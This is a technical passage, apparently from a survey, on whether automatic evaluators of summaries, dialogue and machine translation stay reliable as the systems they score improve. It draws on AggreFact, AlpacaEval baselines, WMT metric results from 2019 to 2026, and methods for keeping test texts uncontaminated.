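Spearman's ρ is 0.88 over all eight systems, but it is 1 for the four old systems and 0 for the four new ones. The evaluator is equally accurate on both groups, but an error of 0.2 can reorder systems that are 0.1 apart.

Statisticians call this range restriction. If an evaluator's score equals true quality plus an unrelated random error, its Pearson correlation with quality, which measures how closely the two follow a straight line, is

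r = s / √(s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of quality among the systems, and e is the standard deviation of the errors. With e = 0.3, the correlation is 0.96 when s is 1, 0.71 when s is 0.3, and 0.32 when s is 0.1.

A low correlation among good systems is a problem for anyone choosing between them, whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the correlation is low because of the narrow range and the evaluator's errors are random, averaging over more texts will help. If the evaluator misses the kinds of errors that new systems make, more texts won't help, and the tester needs a different evaluator.

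One way to tell is to select pairs of outputs from each generation whose human ratings differ by a similar amount, say between half a point and a point, and count how often the evaluator prefers the output that people preferred. Similar rates in both generations would point to the narrow range as the cause, while a lower rate on the newer outputs would suggest that the evaluator is missing their errors.

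### AggreFact: three generations of summarisers

The best-known comparison by generation is AggreFact, which Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*. They combined nine datasets, including SummEval, in which people had judged whether summaries matched their articles. After removing duplicates, they sorted the summaries into three groups:

- the oldest, from systems such as Pointer-Generator, a neural network that predates the Transformer design behind today's LLMs;
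- a middle group from early Transformers such as BERTSum and GPT-2;
- the newest, from fine-tuned versions of BART, PEGASUS and T5.

Nine evaluators classified each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. Tang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of consistent summaries and the share of inconsistent summaries that an evaluator classified correctly. Guessing gives 50%. These are some of the results on CNN/DailyMail articles.

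| Evaluator | Oldest (2,166 summaries) | Middle (375) | Newest (559) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| ChatGPT with a simple yes-or-no prompt | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 |

QAFactEval and QuestEval both work by asking questions and comparing the answers that the summary and the article give. Weighting each group by its size shows how they would compare on the whole set:

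QAFactEval: (2,166 × 80.3 + 375 × 69.1 + 559 × 61.6) / 3,100 = 75.6

QuestEval: (2,166 × 65.2 + 375 × 64.3 + 559 × 63.7) / 3,100 = 64.8

QAFactEval leads by about 11 points overall but trails by 2 points on the newest summaries. Its lead comes almost entirely from the oldest systems, whose summaries make up 70% of the test. The weighting behind the overall figure is approximate. Balanced accuracy gives consistent and inconsistent summaries equal weight, so the true figure also depends on how many of each a group contains.

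All nine evaluators did better on the oldest group than on the newest, by 13 points on average. Their rankings in the two groups have a Spearman correlation of only 0.4. QAFactEval drops from first to fifth, while QuestEval rises from last to third.

But those positions are uncertain. An evaluator that gives a numerical score needs a threshold to turn the score into a yes or no. For the figures above, Tang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each dataset and group. When they used a single threshold on the newest summaries, QuestEval scored 70.2 and QAFactEval 67.8, a difference that was not statistically significant, and SummaC-Conv fell from first place to fifth. The data therefore support the conclusion that QAFactEval's large lead disappears on newer systems, but not that QuestEval is better.

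Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to the obvious errors in the oldest summaries, such as repetition. Range restriction cannot fully explain it, because the task was to classify summaries rather than rank systems of similar quality.

The same pattern did not appear on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with very short summaries. QAFactEval scored 60.5 on the oldest XSum summaries and 65.9 on the newest, while QuestEval scored 59.7 on the oldest and 61.6 on the newest. All four ChatGPT-based evaluators did best on the group in between. XSum summaries reword the article more and contain more errors, which makes them hard to check regardless of age. Testers therefore shouldn't assume that newer outputs are always harder to evaluate.

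XSum is also an example of a benchmark with both old outputs and contamination. Tang and colleagues left out results for another evaluator, DAE, on the two older XSum groups because DAE had been trained on human labels from the same data.

### When the best evaluator changes

Two years before AggreFact, *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* found that the best evaluator on old summaries could be one of the worst on newer ones. The researchers collected summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 25 of the best systems of the time, 11 extractive and 14 abstractive. They split each reference summary into short facts, about ten on average, and crowd workers marked which facts each system's summary conveyed. The researchers then tested eight evaluators on these new ratings and on ratings from the TAC competitions of 2008 and 2009.

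On the TAC data, the best evaluators were MoverScore, which compares word meanings, and JS-2, which compares how often pairs of neighbouring words occur. When used to rank the newer extractive systems, both had a correlation of only about 0.1 with human judgments. ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, was the best evaluator on the newer abstractive systems and on the full set.

Differences in the data could also explain the result. TAC systems summarised several articles at once, and each task had several references, whereas CNN/DailyMail systems summarise one article with one reference. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a ranking of evaluators may not transfer to other data than that the systems' age is the reason.

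The researchers also looked for range restriction by keeping only the systems with the highest human scores. As they kept fewer systems, the evaluators' correlations with human scores fell and eventually became negative, both on TAC 2008 and on the 25 newer systems together. But ROUGE-2 remained highly correlated with human scores on the abstractive systems alone, and several evaluators' correlations rose on the extractive systems alone. These results fit what Bhandari and colleagues found about narrow ranges of quality, but they come from very few systems, and the researchers did no significance tests.

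Results can also depend on whether a metric ranks systems or individual summaries. MoverScore's correlation was 0.05 when it ranked the extractive systems but 0.74 when it ranked their summaries of the same article. A check that groups systems by generation should therefore use the comparison the evaluator will make in practice.

### Outputs from large language models

The newest systems in AggreFact are now old, and none of its summaries come from an LLM of the ChatGPT era. Studies have found that some of the errors in older benchmarks have almost disappeared from LLM outputs.

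In *Soda-Eval*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) read 100 conversations written by GPT-3.5 and compared the errors in them with those another team had found in chatbots from before 2022.

| Problem in the reply | Older chatbots | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 71% |
| Irrelevant to the conversation | 48% | 0% |
| Lacks common sense | 28% | 12% |
| Incoherent, for example contradictory | 15% | 14% |
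| Repetitive | 7% | 8% |

An evaluator could do well on the older replies by catching irrelevant ones, which it would rarely need to do for GPT-3.5. Contradictions were about as common in GPT-3.5's replies as in the older ones. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of its conversations while the older chatbots talked with people. Still, reading 100 current outputs and counting the errors is an easy first check on any old benchmark.

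Mendonça and colleagues later built a benchmark of more than 120,000 replies and had GPT-4 list each reply's problems and give it an overall rating. People who checked a sample accepted 86% of GPT-4's decisions about problems. GPT-4's overall ratings correlated at 0.73 with the average human rating, close to the 0.75 for individual annotators. But an evaluator does well on this benchmark by agreeing with GPT-4, even where GPT-4 is wrong. The replies were also written by GPT-3.5, so they too have become dated.

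*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains human labels for 660 summaries by ten LLMs from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Evaluators must detect hallucinations, meaning statements that the source article does not support. The best evaluator reached a balanced accuracy of 58%, and most were close to 50%.

That result is weak evidence about the effect of age, because Bao and colleagues kept articles whose summaries five popular detectors often disagreed about. Detectors already catch obvious hallucinations, so this selection saved the annotators' time. A similar selection from old summaries would also have produced low scores. FaithBench is therefore a useful test of difficult cases, but it cannot show how well evaluators do on ordinary LLM summaries.

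*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairer comparison because it runs the same evaluators on AggreFact's newest group and on three sets of LLM summaries (RAGTruth, TofuEval and FaithBench). The table gives the evaluators' balanced accuracy at judging whole summaries.

| Evaluator | AggreFact, newest group | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
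|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | 78.9 | 53.4 | 56.5 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore-large | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B as judge | 78.4 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |

HHEM-1.0, a small model trained to detect hallucinations, matched Qwen2.5 72B, a much larger LLM judge, on the older summaries but scored 28 points lower on RAGTruth. Someone relying on the older data could have chosen HHEM-1.0 because it is cheaper to run, and ended up with an evaluator that did little better than guessing on RAGTruth.

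The change in ranking recurred, but the general fall in accuracy did not, since both LLM judges in the table did better on RAGTruth and TofuEval than on AggreFact. Part of HHEM-1.0's fall may be due to the texts rather than the systems that wrote them. When Tamber and colleagues split the summaries into single claims, HHEM-1.0 scored 66.2 on RAGTruth.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, separated the effect of age from that of range restriction more cleanly. They trained judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, both written by the same model. Because every pair had one right answer and one wrong, a narrower range of quality could not make the newer pairs harder. On competition maths problems, every judge trained on answers from older, weaker models lost accuracy on answers from newer, stronger ones. Retraining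 on newer answers improved accuracy by up to 7.6 points. The study used maths and multiple-choice questions with definite answers, so the size of the effect may differ for summaries.

Some simple metrics still work on recent tasks. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a test of questions about local knowledge, BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated above 0.85 with human judgments when ranking whole systems on text questions, but they were less reliable on individual answers. Old metrics can therefore still be good enough for comparing systems, especially if the references are short and factual.

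Two studies from 2026 suggest that evaluators still need separate checks for each source of outputs. *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* measured how well evaluators agreed with people, separately for each model that answered a set of statistics problems. BERTScore, which compares word meanings, tracked human correctness scores for some models' answers but not for others. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a different LLM judge came first on each of three benchmarks. Many of the differences between the judges were small, so some of these changes in rank could be due to chance.

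There is fairly strong evidence that rankings of evaluators change with the systems being scored, but only weak evidence that evaluators always get worse on newer outputs. The summaries in RAGTruth, TofuEval and FaithBench all come from models released by 2024, so even the 2025 comparison cannot show which evaluator is best for the systems of late 2026. In translation, researchers retest evaluators every year on new systems.

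### Old baselines in pairwise comparisons

An outdated system used as the baseline can also distort benchmarks that collect fresh outputs. In these benchmarks, an LLM judge compares each model's reply with the baseline's reply to the same prompt. The model's score is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, with each tie counting as half a win. As models improve, they all win nearly every comparison with an old baseline.

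The original baseline in *AlpacaEval*, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, became outdated. GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3% against it, which left less than 5 percentage points for later improvement. AlpacaEval 2.0 switched the baseline to a version of GPT-4 Turbo.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of analysing such comparisons, shows how much information an old baseline loses. It gives each system a strength s, and the chance that system i beats baseline b is

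P = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(s_b))

Suppose one new model is 0.5 units stronger than another. If the baseline is exactly as strong as the weaker model, the two models' win rates against it are 62% and 50%. If the baseline is 3 units below the weaker model, the win rates are 97.1% and 95.3%. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the 12-point gap is about 5 times its standard error, while the 1.8-point gap is about 1.9 times its standard error. The old baseline therefore makes it hard to be sure which model is better.

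Replacing the old baseline with the strongest new model doesn't solve this problem. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 models as the baseline for Arena-Hard v2.0, a set of 750 difficult prompts. They compared the ranking each baseline produced with the ranking from all possible pairs of models, using Kendall's τ, another rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. With Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level model, τ was 0.96. It fell to 0.83 with Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models tested, and to 0.82 with o3, the strongest.

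Very strong and very weak baselines are uninformative for the same reason. OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those comparisons didn't help rank the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated that reliably detecting a 55-to-45 preference between two models would take 1,372 prompts with o3 as the baseline, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has, and 1,012 even with the most informative baseline.

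An old baseline can remain useful for a while. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* data compare 72 models with a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, and the best, o1-mini, has an average score of only 0.79 out of 1. By late 2025, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) was using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the baseline for the same benchmark. A baseline's usefulness depends on whether its strength is near the middle of the models under test, which a tester can check from the win rates. Win rates against different baselines are not comparable, so anyone who changes the baseline has to rerun the comparisons for the older models too.

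### Claims that outlive their models

Conclusions about what "LLMs" can do may also be based on models that newer ones have replaced. If the developer has withdrawn a model, nobody can rerun the experiment to check the results.

In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries Generated by Large (and Small) Language Models*, Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025) tested seven summarisers that newer models had overtaken, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, BART and Mistral 7B. They ran them on BBC articles and used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check the summaries for errors. Citing earlier studies, they wrote that LLM evaluators could tell good summaries from bad ones but could not tell which good summary was best. The evaluators in those studies were at least as old as the studies themselves, so a reader in 2026 shouldn't treat this as a limit on current LLM judges.

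Gilhuly and Shahzad acknowledged that their models would no longer be among the best by the time the paper appeared. They argued that comparing small models with large ones would still be useful, since many organisations need a model that is cheap or that they can run on their own computers. That is reasonable, as long as readers apply the results only to those particular models.

Claims about what models can't do generally go out of date faster than claims about what they can do. If GPT-3.5 could write accurate summaries of short news articles, current models probably can too, but a task it failed at is very weak evidence that current models can't do it. Anyone citing a claim about a limit should name the model and its date.

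### Reasons to keep old outputs

Old outputs remain useful because evaluators still have to recognise bad text, which can come from small, cheap models or from a good model with a faulty setting. A benchmark that contains only excellent summaries cannot test whether an evaluator would notice a terrible one. Old systems provide bad summaries that people have already rated, and their errors are more realistic than ones a researcher inserts by hand.

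Old ratings are also useful for developing evaluators. Ramprasad and Wallace trained their classifier mostly on older summaries and kept newer benchmarks for testing. This approach uses the old ratings without relying on them to compare evaluators.

Old outputs also make comparisons over time possible. A team that replaces its evaluator can run both versions on the same stored outputs to see how much of a change in scores comes from the new evaluator. Singh, Xu and colleagues found that judges trained on newer answers were about as accurate on old answers as judges trained on the old ones, so an updated evaluator can still work on older material. Comparing a new evaluator with published results from years ago also requires a fixed set of outputs.

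A benchmark can keep its old outputs and report a separate result for each generation of systems, as AggreFact does, then base the choice of evaluator on the newest generation. When AlpacaEval's developers changed the baseline, they kept the old version available through a setting, so users can still reproduce earlier win rates.

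## Re-testing evaluators on current translation systems

WMT, the annual translation competition, has included a test of evaluators since 2008. Unlike AggreFact, WMT updates its test every year, using translations from that year's systems and new human ratings. But the languages, texts and rating method also change, so it is often hard to tell why an evaluator's result has risen or fallen.

### One yearly cycle

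A cycle has four steps:

1. Developers run their translation systems on new source texts. The organisers add translations from general-purpose LLMs and online services.
2. People mark the errors in a selection of the translations.
3. Teams run their evaluators on the same translations before the ratings are public.
4. The organisers measure how well each evaluator agrees with the ratings, both for whole systems and for single segments. A segment is a piece of text with its own score, now often a paragraph.

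Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that the 2025 edition covered 16 language pairs with about 20 systems each. For the 2026 edition, WMT (2026) released the translations on 23 July and set a deadline of 2 August for the evaluators' scores. The ratings were still unpublished when Kim, Park and Kim (2026) described their entry in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*. Collecting the scores before publishing the ratings protects the test from leaked ratings.

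MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) is one of the two main rating methods WMT has used. An annotator highlights each error and labels its type and severity, and a formula turns the labels into a score. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) counted 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for text too garbled to annotate. A segment with one major mistranslation, two minor grammar mistakes and a misplaced comma therefore gets 7.1 error points.

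In ESA (Error Span Annotation), the annotator marks the errors and their severity but not their type, then gives the translation an overall score from 0 to 100 on a slider. The WMT25 guidelines described 0 as broken, 33 as flawed, 66 as good and 100 as perfect. Fourteen of that year's language pairs used ESA and two used MQM.

### Pairwise accuracy

To compare an evaluator with people at the system level, the organisers average the scores for each system and look at every pair of systems:

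pairwise accuracy = pairs that the evaluator and people put in the same order / all pairs

Here is an invented example with three systems.

| System | Mean human score | Evaluator's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 0.81 |
| B | 82 | 0.83 |
| C | 70 | 0.74 |

People and the evaluator agree that A and B are both better than C, but they disagree about which of A and B is better. The pairwise accuracy is therefore 2/3, or about 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

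This measure penalises the evaluator fully for the disagreement about A and B, even though the human scores are so close that people might have reversed the order on another set of texts. Since 2024, WMT has used soft pairwise accuracy, which takes that uncertainty into account:

credit for a pair = 1 − |p from human scores − p from evaluator's scores|

Each p comes from a test of whether the first system is better than the second. It is near 0 if the first is clearly better, 0.5 if the two are equally good and near 1 if the first is clearly worse. If p for A and B is 0.30 from the human scores and 0.60 from the evaluator's, the evaluator gets a credit of 0.70 instead of nothing. With credits of 0.99 and 0.98 for the two easy pairs, its soft pairwise accuracy is 0.89.

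At the segment level, WMT24 and WMT25 compared translations of the same source text, two at a time. An evaluator was right if its scores matched the human judgment of which translation was better or whether the two were tied. Many evaluators give decimal scores that almost never match exactly, so the organisers treated small differences as ties, choosing the cut-off that gave each evaluator its highest accuracy.

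### Results from 2019 to 2025

The WMT19 organisers reported that evaluators performed poorly on strong systems. Range restriction can produce the same result, so this finding did not prove that better translations are harder to evaluate.

By 2024 many of the competing translation systems were LLMs, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Freitag and colleagues found that evaluators could still judge the translations. The table gives the average of system-level and segment-level agreement over three language pairs. The trained metrics in it are models fine-tuned on past human ratings.

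| Evaluator | Type | Average agreement, WMT24 |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24-Hybrid | Trained metric | 0.721 |
| XCOMET | Trained metric | 0.719 |
| gemba_esa | LLM judge | 0.711 |
| chrF | Overlap of character sequences with a reference | 0.608 |
| BLEU | Overlap of word sequences with a reference | 0.589 |

The result applies to English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese, and people rated only the submissions with the highest automatic scores. Some of those submissions contained few errors to find. GPT-4's Spanish translations averaged 0.12 error points per segment, or one minor error in about eight segments.

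WMT25 produced a very different ranking. These are average results for the 14 language pairs with references.

| Evaluator | Type | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge with a reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of word meanings to a reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Overlap of character sequences with a reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
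| MetricX-25 | Trained metric | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Trained metric | 0.709 | 0.539 |

LLM judges were best at ranking systems, while simple comparisons with a reference were best at evaluating individual segments. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by how well the simple methods did. They repeated the system-level analysis with ordinary pairwise accuracy and got nearly the same figures, so the choice of measure did not explain the result. They suggest that the harder texts, longer segments and wider range of languages may have contributed.

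LLM judges probably do poorly on segments partly because they declare too many ties. WMT25 included a control called SENTINEL-SRC, which looks only at the source text and so gives all translations of it the same score. It tied every pair and got a segment accuracy of 0.193, which implies that people tied about 19% of pairs. Llama 4 Maverick ranked systems fairly well (0.730) but scored only 0.176 on segments, probably because it gave many translations the same score. Tie calibration can't correct this, because it can merge close scores but can't separate equal ones. An evaluator that guessed and never declared a tie would get about 0.40, so Claude 4's 0.352 also suggests too many ties.

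The simple methods also need good references. In three language pairs, people rated the reference below many of the machine translations. chrF's system-level agreement was 0.152 lower on these pairs than on the five pairs with the best references, while GPT-4.1's was only 0.030 lower.

The newer systems also sometimes answered in the wrong language, dialect or script, an error that evaluators often missed. Some wrote Serbian in Latin letters when the task called for Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well evaluators could pick out translations that people had scored below 10 out of 100. They used the F1 score, which falls if an evaluator misses bad translations or flags acceptable ones. For English–Serbian, a second human annotator reached 86%, Claude 4 reached 73% and COMET-22 reached 42%.

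### WMT26

The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings of the 2026 edition under the title "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". The systems under test included GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, also gives some of the results, covering the eight language pairs the organisers prioritised.

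| Evaluator | Type | Systems | Segments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | 0.924 | 0.736 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | LLM judge | 0.920 | 0.735 | 0.828 |
| chrF | Overlap of character sequences | 0.890 | 0.601 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | Trained metric | 0.862 | 0.610 | 0.736 |
| gemba-poly | LLM judge using Llama 3.3 70B | 0.884 | 0.510 | 0.697 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Trained metric | 0.822 | 0.540 | 0.681 |

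The best LLM judges now led at the segment level as well as the system level. The Tencent team concludes that all LLM-based evaluators clearly beat conventional ones, but gemba-poly did worse than chrF on both measures, so the choice of model evidently matters a great deal. The team also had an interest in the comparison because it was presenting its own LLM-based evaluator, TransRubric, which averaged 0.832, only 0.002 more than the official entry with the same Gemini model.

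These rows provide little evidence about the claim in the title. They leave out most of the entries, and the only open LLM judge they include has 70 billion parameters, too many to count as compact.

The difference between 0.489 and 0.736 also does not measure how much LLM judges improved on segments, because WMT26 replaced segment accuracy with a correlation between differences in scores, which runs on another scale. WMT26 introduced contrastive ESA, in which annotators rate several translations of a text together. Garland and Berger (2026), who entered an LLM judge, point out in *Pterodactyl* that nobody could know in advance how the new ratings would differ from earlier ones. The references changed too, from texts that professionals wrote from scratch for WMT25 to corrected machine translations or synthetic texts for WMT26. A corrected translation may resemble the output of the system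 that produced the draft, which could give that system an advantage with chrF.

### Do trained metrics still work?

The trained metrics xCOMET and MetricX were among the three best evaluators at WMT24. But Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) write in *North Small Translate*, the AI company Cohere's report on a translation model, that the two metrics "no longer correlate well with human evaluation". They cite the WMT25 findings as evidence.

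Both results can be right, because evaluators' rankings can change between editions. The table compares five evaluators that took part in all three editions, using the average of their system-level and segment-level results. WMT26 used different measures, so its figures can be compared only with each other.

| Evaluator | WMT24 | WMT25 | WMT26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.688 | 0.624 | 0.736 |
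| CometKiwi | 0.640 | 0.505 | 0.575 |
| BERTScore | 0.617 | 0.662 | 0.677 |
| chrF | 0.608 | 0.672 | 0.746 |
| spBLEU | 0.593 | 0.668 | 0.725 |

COMET-22 ranked first of the five evaluators in 2024, fourth in 2025 and second in 2026. The organisers ran the same version of it in 2024 and 2025, so the change in the test must have caused its fall. Someone who chose COMET-22 over chrF based on WMT24 would have been using the weaker of the two in both later editions.

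Cohere still claims more than its cited evidence supports. WMT25 tested xCOMET only as a baseline for locating errors, not as a scorer of translations. It did test MetricX-25 as a scorer, which was worse than GPT-4.1 at ranking systems but better on segments (0.530 against 0.489).

Cohere's own experiment is better evidence about xCOMET. On 24,000 translated segments in ten languages, an LLM judge using GPT-5.4 agreed with people on 50.6% of comparisons, xCOMET-XL on 44.9% and spBLEU on 43.7%. The best LLM judges also outperformed the larger xCOMET-XXL at WMT26. But xCOMET-XXL's system-level agreement of 0.822 is far above chance, so it is more accurate to say that the best LLM judges now agree with people better than xCOMET does.

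This does not prove that trained metrics fell behind because translations got better, since the languages tested also changed. WMT24 used three language pairs with plenty of text online, while WMT25 added languages such as Bhojpuri and Maasai. Lavie and colleagues note that trained metrics do worse in domains they were not trained on and are likely to underrate translations into languages with little data.

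Improved translations may still be part of the explanation. Cohere had people check the same system's translations of WMT24 and WMT26 texts into nine languages. On average, 15.8% of the WMT24 segments contained a major error, compared with 24.0% of the WMT26 segments. However, the annotators and the other systems differed between the two checks, and the Korean rate fell from 29.9% to 19.3%. Kocmi and colleagues argue that when errors are rare, a metric's preference for certain words affects the scores more.

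### Evaluators trained on earlier ratings

Old editions of WMT cannot fairly test metrics trained on them. COMET-22 was trained on ratings from 2017 to 2019, and MetricX-25 on ratings collected between 2015 and 2023. Testing MetricX-25 on WMT23 would therefore use texts whose scores were in its training data. The problem is the same as with a leaked answer key, although training on old ratings is legitimate and the developers disclose it.

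A metric trained on old ratings can also be poorly suited to newer systems. COMET-22 was trained on ratings of translations from before LLMs were in common use, so its training data probably included few translations in the wrong script.

An LLM judge needs no rated translations, but its developers often use some to choose the prompt. Garland and Berger chose their prompt using data from WMT23 and WMT25. They held back about 30% of each dataset for testing, which prevents direct overlap, but the test data still come from the same systems and were rated by the same method. The underlying LLM may also have been trained on the ratings, because WMT publishes them on GitHub.

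A tester should list the WMT editions used to train or tune each evaluator and compare evaluators only on later ones. For an LLM judge, the ratings should also be newer than the model's training data. This leaves very little usable data for the newest evaluators, often a single edition.

### Systems tuned to an evaluator

Some translation systems generate many candidate translations and keep the one that an evaluator scores highest. Others are trained with the evaluator's score as the reward. Both methods favor translations that the evaluator scores too highly, as well as those that deserve their high scores.

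Suppose two candidates both deserve 80 points, but the evaluator gives one 77 and the other 84. The system keeps the second, whose score is 4 points too high. Random errors normally cancel out over thousands of segments, but here the system selects for errors that raise its score.

At WMT25, Shy-hunyuan-MT led the preliminary automatic ranking in all but one language pair, but people ranked it considerably lower. The organisers had warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use an evaluator to select their translations. The two rankings alone don't prove that this caused the difference.

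Lavie and colleagues measured the effect on the evaluators by recalculating system-level agreement with only the systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, mostly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services.

| Evaluator | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |

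The trained metrics improved, while GPT-4.1 and chrF hardly changed. COMET-22's gap to chrF shrank from 0.080 to 0.016, and its gap to GPT-4.1 from 0.140 to 0.070. Tuning could therefore explain most of chrF's surprising lead over COMET-22, but not all of GPT-4.1's. This estimate is rough because removing systems also changes how much the remaining ones differ in quality.

LLM judges may lose this advantage as developers tune systems to them. Kocmi and colleagues used an LLM judge's score as the reward in one stage of training North Small Translate, which they entered in WMT26 as Cohere CAT+. That stage improved some scores but made translations worse in a few languages with little data. They blame the judge's weakness in those languages, and later added a short round of training to repair the damage. Their main results also come from an LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, so North Small Translate's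 lead over its competitors needs to be confirmed by human ratings.

### When the same score means different quality

An evaluator can treat systems unequally even without deliberate tuning. In *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) examined XCOMET on Chinese–English translations from WMT23. Among segments that XCOMET scored at 0.7, the average human MQM score (closer to zero is better) was −5.2 for Lan-BridgeMT, the system people rated highest, and −10.2 for NLLB-Greedy, the system they rated lowest.

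To measure the effect, they fitted one curve for all 15 systems that predicts the human score from the XCOMET score. They then compared each system's predicted average with its real one:

deviation of a system = predicted average human score − actual average human score

system dependence = largest deviation − smallest deviation

| System | Average XCOMET score | Actual human average | Predicted human average | Deviation |
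|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | 0.889 | −2.10 | −2.92 | −0.82 |
| ONLINE-M | 0.820 | −5.43 | −4.91 | +0.53 |
| NLLB-Greedy | 0.831 | −6.57 | −4.58 | +2.00 |

The system dependence is 2.00 − (−0.82), or about 2.8 MQM points. People rated Lan-BridgeMT 4.5 points ahead of NLLB-Greedy, but the gap predicted from XCOMET is only 1.7 points.

Some of this would happen with any imperfect evaluator, even one that treated all systems alike. A score of 0.7 is low for a good system, so the evaluator has probably underrated that translation. For a weak system, the same score is more likely to be too high. A single curve for all systems will therefore tend to underrate the best ones and overrate the worst.

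The comparison between ONLINE-M and NLLB-Greedy is more worrying. People rated ONLINE-M more than a point higher, yet its average XCOMET score over 1,976 segments was lower. Random errors should mostly cancel out over that many segments, so something about NLLB-Greedy's translations probably inflated their XCOMET scores. The study used only WMT23 data, and the size of the effect may differ for newer evaluators.

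LLM judges may also have preferences of this kind. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to rank the WMT26 entries, which included human translations written from scratch and machine translations that people had corrected. In the two language pairs that had both, the corrected translations came first and the ones from scratch came 15th. The corrected translations may have been better, or the judge may rank texts higher when they stay close to the source's structure. Kim and colleagues say only human ratings can settle the question.

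A metric's good average result at WMT therefore doesn't guarantee that it will fairly score a system that was not in the test. The result also may not carry over to other subjects. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) report agreement of 0.78 to 0.83 for metrics on chemistry texts, which the metrics had not been trained on, compared with 0.96 for human annotators.

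Even the latest edition, WMT26, is already slightly out of date. Its entries include GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while *Hy-MT3* compares its models with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Anyone who uses an evaluator to rank such models should also have people rate a sample of each model's translations, to check whether the same score still means the same quality.

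## Collecting new test texts and keeping them unseen

When a benchmark's texts may have leaked, its makers can replace them with new ones, keep the next set private, alter the old items, or publish the texts in a format that is hard to train on. WMT collects new texts every year, and its 2025 edition is a well-documented example of how much work that takes.

### How WMT25 found its texts

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers looked for texts too recent for the competing systems to have trained on. The news articles were published in February 2025. For English, the organisers took only opinion pieces, which tend to be more literary than event reports and harder to translate. The social media posts came from Mastodon in March and April 2025. A program collected random posts from the previous hour,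 fetched the missing posts in each conversation and removed probable spam and bots. People then picked conversations with varied topics and informal language. Mastodon had too little Czech, so the organisers used messages that people had typed into a Czech translation service and agreed to share. The English fiction was an amateur story published online in April 2025.

The organisers used only texts originally written in the source language. Translated texts have unnatural wording that can distort the results. They would also add a contamination risk, because the original article may be online and could serve as a ready-made reference.

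Human translators then wrote new references. The English news, fiction, speech and social media texts came to about 37,000 words, all of which had to be translated into each target language. These translations and the human ratings are the main costs of scheduled renewal, and they recur every year.

To make the test harder, the organisers collected more text than they needed and selected documents with sentinel-src-25, a model that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it. They averaged its predictions over each document's paragraphs, kept the hardest documents, and read them to remove any that were merely garbled. They did this for news, speech and social media, but had too little text in the other domains to be selective.

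Hard documents leave more room to distinguish good systems, but scores on them do not reflect performance on a typical news article. Scores may also fall from one year to the next even if the systems have not changed. The predictor learned what is difficult from earlier translations, so it may favour texts that were hard for older systems over those that are hard for current ones.

WMT25's protection against leaks was also temporary. The sources, references, submitted translations and human ratings are now on GitHub, so training data collected in 2026 may include all of them.

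### Two stories from 1938 and 1942
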